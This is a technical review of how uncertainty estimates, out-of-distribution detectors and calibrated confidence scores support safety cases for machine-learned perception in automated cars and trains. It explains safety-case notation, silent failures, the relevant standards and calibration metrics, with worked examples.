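# Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection in safety arguments for driving perception

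## Background: safety cases, learned perception and unfamiliar inputs

Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection are two families of techniques for telling, while a machine-learned model is running, when its output deserves less trust. An uncertainty estimate is a number for how likely an output is to be wrong. An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the model's training data and raises a flag when the difference is too large. Developers of automated cars use both in safety arguments for perception, the software that turns camera, lidar and radar data into a description of the road. They argue, roughly, that although nobody can train or test the software on everything it will meet, these techniques will flag anything unfamiliar, and the car can then slow down, stop or hand over to a driver. This argument covers several different claims, and the evidence supports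 some better than others.

### What a perception component does

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) divides driving software into sensing, perception, planning and control. The planner relies on the output of perception, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the planner computes a path as if the pedestrian were not there.

Object detection means finding the objects in an image and putting a labelled box round each. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a detector conceptually as two steps. The first finds objects and gives the corner coordinates of a box for each. The second passes the contents of each box to a classifier, which assigns a label such as "car" or "stop sign". Either step can go wrong. The detector may miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed, or it may confuse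 a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. It may also identify a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so that the car brakes on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit. Missed objects are a problem for any scheme that gives each box a confidence score, because they have no box to score.

Semantic segmentation assigns a class (such as road, pavement, person or sky) to every pixel, so its output is a map of the image rather than a list of objects.

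Developers usually build both kinds of component by supervised learning. They collect images, have people label them with the right answers, and assume that some unknown function f maps each image to its answer. Training adjusts a second function, h, until its outputs on the collected images are close to the labels. The developers want h to agree with f on other images too, but training does not guarantee this.

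Some cars now use end-to-end systems, which map sensor data straight to a planned path without a separate perception component. Stratil and colleagues name Wayve and NVIDIA among the companies adopting them. These systems have no explicit perception output, which makes them harder to validate. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses segmentation and detection as teachers during training, but the finished car drives without them. Arguments about flagging a detector's mistakes therefore apply most directly to cars that still compute bounding boxes or segmentation maps while driving.

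### Why specification and testing both fall short

Conventional safety engineering starts from a specification. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, assumes that developers can specify a component's safety requirements completely and check each stage of the design against them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2018) define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This definition is sensible, but it describes people and roads, and nobody knows how to turn it into a complete rule about pixel values. It also leaves some cases to the judgement of whoever labels the images, such as whether someone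 with one foot on a stationary scooter is a rider.

The difficulty comes from the category "pedestrian", not from perception in general. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* contrasts "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", which no one can specify completely, with "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which engineers could specify precisely and program conventionally using lidar or radar. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the second requirement can sometimes replace the first, but not when the car has to distinguish a person from another obstacle.

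A training set cannot replace the missing specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set covers only the cases in it and may under-represent the dangerous ones, which tend to be rare. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* counts the ISO 26262 methods that still apply without a specification, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it, and finds that only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods do. That count is for software whose inner workings engineers can read, and they cannot read those of a neural network. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that engineers cannot fully verify a system without a full specification, and that perception testing is in general incomplete. In the interview study *Requirements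 Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners struggle to write requirements upfront and often rely on lists of scenarios and on a description of where the car may drive.

Testing every possible input is not feasible either. Paterson and colleagues point out that a single high-definition colour frame holds over 6 million values. If each value can take 256 levels, the number of possible frames has about fifteen million digits. This figure overstates the problem, because nearly all of those frames are noise that no camera will ever record. But no one can list the frames that a camera will record, so a test set is always a sample from a collection with unknown boundaries.

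### The safety case and its notation

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The nuclear, rail and aerospace industries used safety cases long before they were written for neural networks. Many authors draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British non-profit, now maintains the notation's definition.

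SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements. A goal is a claim. A strategy describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals beneath it, and a solution refers to an item of evidence. Context fixes the scope in which a claim holds. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification explains why the author chose a claim or strategy. SupportedBy arrows link goals to whatever supports them, and InContextOf arrows attach the context, assumptions and justifications.

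The following small example shows how the parts of a safety case fit together. Its figures come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which derives requirements for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The second strategy is an illustrative addition. The "monitor" in the example is a runtime component that scores each input or output and raises a flag when the score crosses a threshold. Some papers call it a supervisor or a safety cage.

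- **Goal G1.** The object detector identifies pedestrians at crossings well enough for the car to stop safely.
- **Context.** The car drives itself on UK roads, in daylight, in variable weather.
- **Assumption.** Pedestrians cross the road only at the crossing.
- **First strategy.** Argue from tested performance under the stated conditions.
  - **Goal G2.** From 50 metres away, the detector misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five and places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.
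  - **Solution.** Test results on labelled images of crossings.
- **Second strategy.** Argue from the flagging of unfamiliar inputs.
  - **Goal G3.** When an input is unlike the training data, the monitor raises a flag in time for the car to react safely.
  - **Solution.** Test results for the monitor on a set of unfamiliar images.

Each strategy, with the goals and evidence beneath it, is an argument leg. Under SCSC's rules, a goal with two strategies beneath it needs both. In the example, G2 covers images like those in the test set and G3 has to cover the rest, so G1 is not fully supported if either fails. The second leg may also add confidence where the first already applies, depending on whether the two fail on the same images. SCSC states that the notation documents an argument and does not establish its truth, so a reviewer still has to decide whether G2 and G3 together are enough.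 The weak point is G3, which standards and published safety cases word in more than one way.

### Inside the design domain, outside the training data

The context in the example is an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developers designed the system to drive. An ODD limits the conditions the detector must handle. If it excludes night, the detector need not work at night, but something else must then keep the car from driving itself after dark. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the model's training data, whether or not it lies inside the ODD.

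People define the operational design domain (ODD) in words, but the edge of the training distribution is implicit in whatever images the developers happened to collect.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, represent the relation between the ODD and OOD inputs as regions. The outermost region is everything a system could experience. The ODD lies inside it, and the region that the model covers only approximates the ODD. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images falls inside the ODD but is OOD for the model, which may never have learned it.

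The diagram by Hodge and colleagues also has gaps inside the model's own region, for signs that the model failed to learn because the developers tuned training for the best overall score. They count these signs as OOD too, which is broader than the term's usual meaning. Such a sign may be common in the training data, in which case a monitor that measures distance from that data would not flag it.

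A car can also be outside its ODD while its inputs resemble the training data. If the ODD excludes night but the developers trained on a public dataset with many night scenes, this happens whenever the car drives after dark. A monitor for OOD inputs is therefore a poor substitute for a check on whether the car has left its ODD. Practitioners in the study by Habibullah and colleagues also named this check as a challenge.

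Inputs can become unfamiliar through covariate shift or semantic shift. In covariate shift, the same kinds of object appear under changed conditions, such as when a detector trained on daytime images is used at night. The distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same, because a pedestrian in the dark should still be labelled "pedestrian". In semantic shift, the car meets kinds of object that the training labels do not cover. If the labels are "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", none is correct for someone on an electric scooter, so the detector will either give the rider one of these labels or treat the rider as background. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" more broadly, to include cases where the definition of an existing label changes.

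### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A distant pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van occupies only a few pixels, which may fit a person and a litter bin equally well. A closer view would resolve the ambiguity, but more training images would not. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the training data contained no wheelchair users, the model's output for one is unreliable even in full view at noon. Adding training images of wheelchair users would reduce this uncertainty.

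Covariate shift can raise both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although Hodge and colleagues pair it with aleatoric uncertainty and pair semantic shift with epistemic uncertainty. Fog, for example, is a covariate shift that blurs the image and destroys information, which raises aleatoric uncertainty. But a model that has seen little fog is also poor at using the information that remains, which raises epistemic uncertainty. Training on foggy images would reduce only the epistemic part. The distinction matters because a technique that measures one kind of uncertainty can give a low reading while the other is high.

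### Unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any fault in the electronics or software, for example because the system cannot correctly perceive its surroundings. It sorts scenarios by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether developers know of them, and it requires developers to reduce the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must use statistics-based testing to show that they have done so. However, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard supplies no metric for the size of the set of hazardous scenarios.

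"Unknown" describes what the developers are aware of, whereas "OOD" describes the data, so an input can be one without being the other. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) comes close to equating them when it gives samples from outside the training distribution as its example of the unsafe and unknown. Developers may know that their dataset has too little snow, so an OOD input can be a known problem. Conversely, a pedestrian whose coat matches the wall behind her may resemble thousands of training images and still go undetected, and the developers may be unaware of the problem until it happens.

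### Silent failure

Most perception errors are harmless. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, define a misperception as any frame in which the component's output differs from the true answer, and separate hazardous misperceptions from benign ones. Missing a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close to the car but not when it is far away. The danger often comes from errors over a run of frames. One of their example patterns is a drive in which at least 30% of the frames contain a missed object within 20 metres. Similarly, Gauerhof and colleagues can tolerate a miss in one frame out of five because the next component in their design ignores single-frame changes.

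The timing of a flag also matters. In the crossing example, the car must decide to stop when it is 50 metres away. At 60 km/h it covers that distance in three seconds, so a flag raised after two seconds is of little use.

A silent failure occurs when the perception output is wrong in a way that matters for safety and the monitor raises no flag in time.

| | Flag in time | No flag in time |
|---|---|---|
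| **Perception right, or wrong only harmlessly** | False alarm | Normal driving |
| **Perception wrong in a way that matters** | Caught failure | **Silent failure** |

The rows of this table concern the detector's errors, not whether the scene was unfamiliar. A novelty monitor can therefore work as designed and still be counted as wrong. It produces a false alarm if it flags an unfamiliar scene that the detector handled correctly, and a silent failure if it doesn't flag an ordinary scene on which the detector failed.

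The rate of silent failures is P(wrong) × P(no flag in time | wrong), where "wrong" means wrong in a way that matters. A test on a set of unfamiliar images measures P(flag | OOD), which can be high even when most hazardous errors go unflagged. In a hypothetical example, a detector makes 100 hazardous errors, 40 on unfamiliar inputs and 60 on familiar ones, and a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs in time and no familiar ones. If the 95% rate also holds for the 40 unfamiliar inputs that cause errors, the monitor catches 38 of those errors. It misses the other 2 and all 60 errors on familiar inputs, for a total of 62 silent failures.

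## The claims that monitors and uncertainty estimates were asked to support

In the crossing example, goal G3 is that whenever an input is unlike the training data, the monitor will raise a flag in time for the car to react safely. Since 2017, researchers and engineers have offered uncertainty estimates and novelty detectors as evidence for several claims, some about a single camera frame and some about a whole fleet of cars. The safety standards require something weaker than G3.

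### Research proposals and lists of concerns

In 2017 McAllister, Gal and colleagues wrote in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that a safe car has to recognise when one of its components faces an unfamiliar context. They called modelling the car's uncertainty "a sensible way to measure unfamiliarity" and proposed building every component with Bayesian deep learning. A Bayesian neural network typically has a probability distribution over its weights, instead of the single number per weight in an ordinary network. It therefore gives a range of answers rather than one, and the spread of that range measures its uncertainty.

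Their example is an oncoming car about to turn across the automated car's path. Perception detects the oncoming car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. A conventional network passes on one answer, so later components get no sign that the car might turn. A Bayesian network may make the same mistake, but it also passes on its uncertainty about the lane and the indicator. The prediction component can then compute a probability that the oncoming car will turn, and the planner can use that probability to avoid a crash.

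The example is hypothetical, and it assumes that the network is unsure when it is wrong, which is the claim that most needs evidence. McAllister and colleagues illustrate this with a few images. In one, a depth-estimation network estimates the wrong depth for the reflective window of a red car and reports high uncertainty there. They also warn that existing approximations can understate a model's uncertainty.

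The planner in this scheme weighs uncertainty continuously rather than responding to an alarm. The prediction and planning components must therefore accept probabilities as input, and McAllister and colleagues knew of no research on scene prediction with probabilistic inputs. A monitor with a threshold is cruder, but developers can add one to a car with a conventional planner.

Czarnecki and Salay made a more modest proposal. They treat perception as a kind of measurement, whose uncertainty developers must estimate and keep within bounds. The seven factors they list as contributing to this uncertainty include the definition of the object, the coverage of the training scenarios, the difficulty of the scene, the sensors and the labelling. Another is uncertainty about what the model has learned, for which they suggest Bayesian deep learning. A low-confidence detection then indicates a weakness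 that developers should diagnose and repair, for example with more training data.

The seventh factor is uncertainty about whether the conditions on the road match those in training. To estimate it, they suggest a novelty detector such as an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images and so rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. They want to use the detector to measure how often novel inputs appear. This rate describes a stretch of driving and gives no guarantee about any single frame. They left the safety-case argument to later work.

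Engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch went further in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), which lists nine safety concerns and ten mitigations. They write that, ideally, a network "should reliably indicate if its prediction can be trusted or not", so that the car could give more weight to other sensors, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand over to the driver. They accept that confidence information may not improve perception itself, but call it "a vital enabler of a safety argument".

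In their table of concerns and mitigations, Willers and colleagues list reliable confidence information as a mitigation for five of the nine concerns, more than any other measure, including testing. The five are unrepresentative data, drift over time, rare critical situations, brittleness (large changes in output after small changes in input) and unreliable confidence itself. So if developers can't make the confidence reliable, they also lose a mitigation for the other four. Willers and colleagues left open how to determine whether a confidence measure is reliable enough for driving.

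Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, expand the nine concerns to fourteen in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. They still regard reliable uncertainty estimates as key, because the system can use them to decide when to reduce its functions. But they add that an estimate produced by a neural network suffers from the same generalisation errors as the network's other outputs. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, also degrades on data from outside the training distribution. This is a problem for G3, because its argument leg has to cover such data.

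### Two German projects

Germany's economics ministry paid for part of the work by Willers and colleagues through KI Absicherung, a German project on safeguarding AI in automated driving. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, describes the project's vision as making the safety of AI-based driving functions "provable". Schwalbe, then at the car-parts supplier Continental, lists monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs as a system-level measure used while the car drives, along with input filtering, voting between redundant components and checks for plausible outputs. Schwalbe gives uncertainty estimation as one way to do this monitoring.

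Schwalbe also sets conditions for any method that supplies evidence to a safety case. The method must measure what the argument needs, engineers must know that it works, and they must apply it correctly. A performance claim also needs representative test data. This last condition is hard to meet for a novelty detector, because nobody can draw a representative sample of unforeseen inputs. The project's use case was pedestrian detection in single frames, but Schwalbe also lists instability over time as a safety concern and checks for consistency over time as a runtime measure.

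The safe.trAIn project took up the same problem for a driverless regional train. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) lists a safety argument for AI-based obstacle detection among the project's aims, and describes the general problem of assuring driverless trains on open track as unsolved. The project's method starts from a list of AI safety concerns. Engineers turn each concern into goals and then into verifiable requirements, and collect evidence until they can argue that the concern is absent. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) illustrates the method on a network that marks the track in camera images.

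In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) describe safety monitoring in operation, with methods such as out-of-distribution detection, as one of five pillars of the project's argument. The other four are development processes fitted to perception, unconventional redundancy in the architecture, an understanding of why the functions behave as they do, and tests on real and simulated data. According to Thomas and Conrad, the architecture matters because a machine-learned component on its own can reach only the lower levels of safety integrity (the standards' grades of required rigour), so other parts of the system have to compensate for its remaining errors.

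The project also has a numerical target, which is rare in this literature. It considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, meaning the function may fail one in a hundred times that the train needs it.

### The York review

In an October 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues at the University of York make the broadest statement of what detectors are for. They expect out-of-distribution detection to be "a vital component" of the safety cages around autonomous systems. They write that such systems should at least be able to identify unknown scenarios, and ideally recover from them.

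The review follows a development lifecycle adapted in part from AMLAS, York's guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, which Paterson and Habli co-wrote. Hodge and colleagues credit AMLAS with the step of arguing, with evidence, that a component that meets its own safety requirements also satisfies those of the system. A detector needs requirements too, and they insist that these be measurable. A maximum false positive rate at a stated true positive rate gives developers a target, which "a robust OOD detector" does not.

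Much of what the review recommends happens before the car drives. Developers can use detectors to find gaps and mislabelled images in their data. During training and verification, they can look for regions where the model is weak and include the frequency and accuracy of detection in the release criteria. Detectors in these roles can be useful even if they miss many individual inputs. The review also recommends using detectors at run time to catch anomalous inputs, notice shifts in the data over time and recognise new scenarios or changes to the ODD.

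Hodge and colleagues also use the detector to identify when the system leaves its ODD, although a clock, map or rain sensor can check some ODD limits more directly.

The review's caveats are at least as useful as its catalogue of techniques. One is that some researchers treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, and so confuse "out-of-distribution" with "unsafe". A system can handle an unknown scenario safely, and a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. Much of the research also examines only the machine-learned component, not how an unfamiliar input affects the vehicle's behaviour. Work on verifying detectors in safety-critical domains has been limited, and results depend heavily on which unfamiliar samples the testers chose.

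Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. McAllister and colleagues had pointed to it in 2017 as a practical shortcut. In their review, Hodge and colleagues judge it and ensembles of several networks insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, but accept both for verification and for systems with low integrity requirements.

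### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 requires developers to reduce the risk from unknown scenarios to an acceptable level. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 13 also requires them to monitor vehicles in the field, both to check their estimate of that risk and to find new risks as the world changes. A detector in the car could help with either task, but by their account the standard does not require one.

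ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds the risks from wrong outputs and other errors of AI components. Thomas and Conrad describe its advice on system architecture as generic, which leaves engineers to design for their own application. Their own list of architectural measures includes out-of-distribution checking, pairing a learned component with a conventional one that checks it, voting among dissimilar networks, and comparing outputs with maps.

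UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, works largely through questions to engineers about what they have considered. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes the monitoring plan that UL 4600 defines. Wagner and Carlan's firm, Edge Case Research, has experience writing and applying the standard, so they know it well but are not detached observers.

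The plan relies on safety performance indicators, which are measurements attached to claims in the safety case. Each indicator has a threshold, and when the measurement crosses it, the claim may be false. Lagging indicators, such as crashes and near hits, measure harm or near-harm directly. Leading indicators, such as the rate of perception failures, give earlier warning. A violation should start a repair process, which may include grounding the fleet. Wagner and Carlan note that all the indicators should be within their limits on the day of deployment, but confidence in them is still low then because data is so scarce. The alarm rate of a novelty detector could serve as a leading indicator.

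According to these accounts, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require an organisation to look for unfamiliar situations over the life of a fleet. Complying with both standards therefore does not show that G3 is true, because G3 requires the car itself to recognise an unfamiliar situation within seconds.

### Three claims, from strongest to weakest

The strongest claim is that the monitor flags every unknown input, which would require P(flag in time | OOD) to be 1 or very close to it. In the literature above, this claim appears as a requirement or an ideal. McAllister and colleagues call it crucial to understand when a context is unfamiliar, and Hodge and colleagues say that systems should be able to identify unknown scenarios, but neither group says that a monitor has achieved this.

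Even if it were true, it would not cover errors on familiar inputs, which made up 60 of the 100 hazardous errors in the earlier hypothetical example.

A more useful claim is that the monitor flags most safety-relevant errors inside the ODD. Willers and colleagues come close to this claim when they discuss how to measure performance. They argue that a network needs to detect only the objects that matter for safety, and that if it misses one, a low confidence value should indicate a possible error.

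Salay and colleagues decide more exactly which errors count by pairing a driving scenario with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it. In one scenario, the car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The hazardous sequences are those in which perception misses an approaching vehicle, or misjudges its position or speed, for long enough that the car begins to turn. Analysis and experiment must establish how long that is. A monitor for this claim must respond to such sequences, whether or not anything in the scene is new.

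The share of errors a monitor must catch depends on how often the detector fails. If a developer adopts the 1% objective from safe.trAIn and the detector alone fails on 5% of the occasions that matter, the monitor has to catch four of every five failures, and each flag has to lead to a safe reaction. If the detector fails on only 2%, catching half is enough. A developer can therefore reach the same target with a better detector and a weaker monitor, and may find the detector easier to test.

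The weakest claim is that somebody notices drift across a fleet over weeks. It fits Czarnecki and Salay's wish to count novel inputs, the field monitoring in ISO 21448, and the indicators in UL 4600. Willers and colleagues describe the rest of the loop, in which a mechanism in the car recognises new and useful data and sends it to a data centre, where engineers retrain and validate the network offline before updating the cars.

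A poor monitor can support this claim. Suppose one flags only 20% of unfamiliar frames and 1% of familiar ones. If the share of unfamiliar frames rises from 1% to 5%, the overall flag rate rises from 1.19% to 1.95%. In a sample of 100,000 frames from separate drives, flags would increase from about 1,190 to about 1,950, far more than chance would produce, so the fleet operator would see the change clearly.

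The calculation fails if the monitor doesn't respond at all to what is new, because the flag rate then stays flat. Fleet monitoring also doesn't protect the first cars that encounter the change. It limits how long a problem lasts, so it cannot replace G3 in an argument about what one car does at one crossing.

### What the strongest claim needs

G3 can support the safety case only if six narrower claims hold. Each has its own defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim, its evidence or the inference from that evidence to the claim.

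1. **The score rises when perception is wrong.** G3 speaks of unfamiliar inputs, but the car needs protection from errors. An unfamiliar object may also look ordinary to the monitor. Hodge and colleagues point out that a known and an unknown object can share texture and shape, so an algorithm that learns such features struggles to separate them however different their meanings are.

2. **The threshold holds on new data.** Developers choose the score at which the monitor raises a flag by using data they already have. On other streets, in other weather or with an ageing camera, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs may both move. Willers and colleagues concede that for many of their mitigations nobody can derive the right threshold analytically.

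3. **The flag comes in time.** The monitor has to finish its computation, and perhaps wait for several suspicious frames, while the car still has room to stop. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, and that even fewer consider the worst case, which is the figure a safety argument needs.

4. **The reaction is safe.** A flag reduces risk only if the car can do something better with it than carry on. Handing over to a driver assumes an attentive driver, and giving more weight to another sensor assumes that the other sensor sees the object. An emergency stop in a motorway lane may be worse than the error that prompted it.

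5. **False alarms are tolerable.** At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of frames produces six false alarms a minute. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many would slow the system and make operators distrust it. They describe a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, whose network may become highly uncertain under a black one, although the colour of the ceiling has no bearing on its task. Thomas and Conrad list the avoidance of unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for driverless trains, so on a railway a false alarm can itself breach a safety goal.

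6. **The monitor does not fail together with the perception model.** Suppose perception is wrong on 5% of frames and the monitor is blind on 5%. If the two failures are independent, a silent failure occurs on one frame in 400. If they fall on the same frames, it occurs on one in 20. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the perception model, which are efficient but closely tied to its performance, from separate algorithms wrapped around it, which give a more independent judgement. Separate code does not guarantee separate failures, though, because developers may train both networks on the same images, with the same gaps.

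## Calibrated confidence scores

Nearly every perception network outputs a confidence score with each answer, so the least computationally demanding monitor is a threshold on that score. It needs no second network and almost no computing time. To support G3, though, the score has to fall when perception is wrong, on new data as well as on the developers' own. Developers usually support such a score with evidence that it is calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten.

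### From logits to calibration error

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and the largest p_k is the confidence. If the logits for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" are 4, 2 and 1, the softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Many detectors instead apply a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each class separately. Sigmoid scores don't have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low for an image patch that fits no class.

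Neither function guarantees that a score of 0.84 means an 84% chance of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of images, so researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

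ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. ECE weights each bin by its number of predictions, which matters for safety. If 10 predictions out of 10,000 fall in a bin where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.8, that bin adds only 0.0008 to the ECE. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) describes ECE as less informative for safety work for this reason. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, avoids the weighting but can depend on a handful of images.

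Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of 4 to 10% on most of the image and text datasets they tried. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much older five-layer design. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can reduce the loss only by raising its confidence.

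### Temperature scaling

The standard repair adjusts the scores after training with a single number, the temperature T.

1. Developers train the network as usual and then freeze its weights.
2. They run it on labelled images that they held back from training, and record the logits.
3. They search for the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on those images, which is the average of −log(p) where p is the probability the network gave to the right label.
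4. In use, the software divides every logit by T before applying the softmax.

With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "pedestrian" drops from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution.

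Temperature scaling helps a monitor less than these figures suggest. If a detector gives each box one sigmoid score, dividing the logits by T preserves the order of the boxes, so a threshold of 0.7 on the scaled scores flags the same boxes as some other threshold on the raw scores. Scaling helps developers choose a threshold because they can read the scores as probabilities, but the scaled scores separate right boxes from wrong ones no better than the raw scores did.

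### When a box counts as right

Researchers usually count a detector's box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A common threshold is an IoU of 0.5, which is the value for a box of the right size that sits a third of its width to one side.

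Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, define calibration for detectors in terms of precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Of 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, 90 should match a real object. Replacing accuracy with precision in the ECE formula gives the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). They also require precision to match the score at each box position and size. One detector they tested on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, was worse calibrated near the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement first appears. To address this, they give the calibrator each box's position and size as well as its score.

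A detector's measured calibration depends on how much overlap (IoU) the tester requires between the predicted and true boxes. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compares three detectors on a standard set of photographs. Faster R-CNN and FCOS have similar calibration errors at an IoU of 0.5, but FCOS is much better calibrated at 0.75. Neither threshold corresponds to a safety requirement. In the crossing example, the detector has to place a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position. For someone half a metre wide, a box 30 centimetres off to one side meets that requirement, but its IoU is 0.25, so the usual test counts it as wrong.

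Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, made position part of the target by requiring confidence to equal precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, dropped the IoU cut-off and made IoU the target, so a box whose IoU with a car is 0.48 should score 0.48 rather than 0. A planner could use such a score to leave more room around a badly placed box. Kuzucu and colleagues also showed how much D-ECE depends on which boxes the tester keeps. One of their five detectors ranked worst when they kept boxes scoring above 0.3 and best when they kept those above 0.7. A calibration error in a safety case is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers give both the IoU and score thresholds, and the score threshold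 should be the one the car uses.

### What calibration leaves out

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.9 on validation images, and 900 of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated at this score. In fog it again gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.9, but only 600 are right. The gap between confidence and precision has grown from 0 to 0.3, and the number of wrong boxes from 100 to 400. A monitor that flags scores below 0.5 misses all 400, because they still score 0.9. The car cannot compute the gap either, because that requires the true labels.

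In practice, confidence scores often fall in bad conditions. Oksuz and colleagues applied artificial fog, blur and noise to images and found that uncertainty rose with the severity of the damage, and that accuracy was lower where uncertainty was higher. A threshold will therefore catch some of the errors that fog causes, but it will miss errors in boxes whose scores stay high, like those in the example.

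Even without fog, calibration describes an average over a population of boxes. Suppose that of the 1,000 validation boxes, 980 show ordinary road users and 20 show people in wheelchairs, who were absent from the training data. If 895 of the ordinary boxes and 5 of the others are right, the total is still 900, although the detector is wrong on 15 of the 20 boxes showing wheelchair users. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every input the same overall average probability, even though its scores then don't show which predictions are more likely to be right. Developers can calibrate separately for wheelchair users once they know they need to and have enough labelled examples, but they can't do this for inputs they haven't foreseen.

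Calibration also leaves out missed objects, because they have no box to score. Küppers and colleagues therefore chose to calibrate against precision. Calibrating against recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, would require scores for missed objects, which the detector's output does not include. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on detecting people in infrared drone images, lists the neglect of missed objects among the known faults of the usual evaluation.

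On road images, missed objects can far outnumber wrong boxes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a result by Oksuz and colleagues for a detector trained on the driving dataset nuImages and tested on another, BDD100K. At the chosen threshold, the detector missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were wrong. A precision-based calibration test covers only the boxes, so it does not account for the missed objects.

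Detectors miss some objects because the boxes around them score below the threshold, and lowering the threshold recovers these objects. Taylor and colleagues tested YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, on road images from BDD100K and from DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, sand and snow. Even when they kept every box that scored at least 0.001, between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box.

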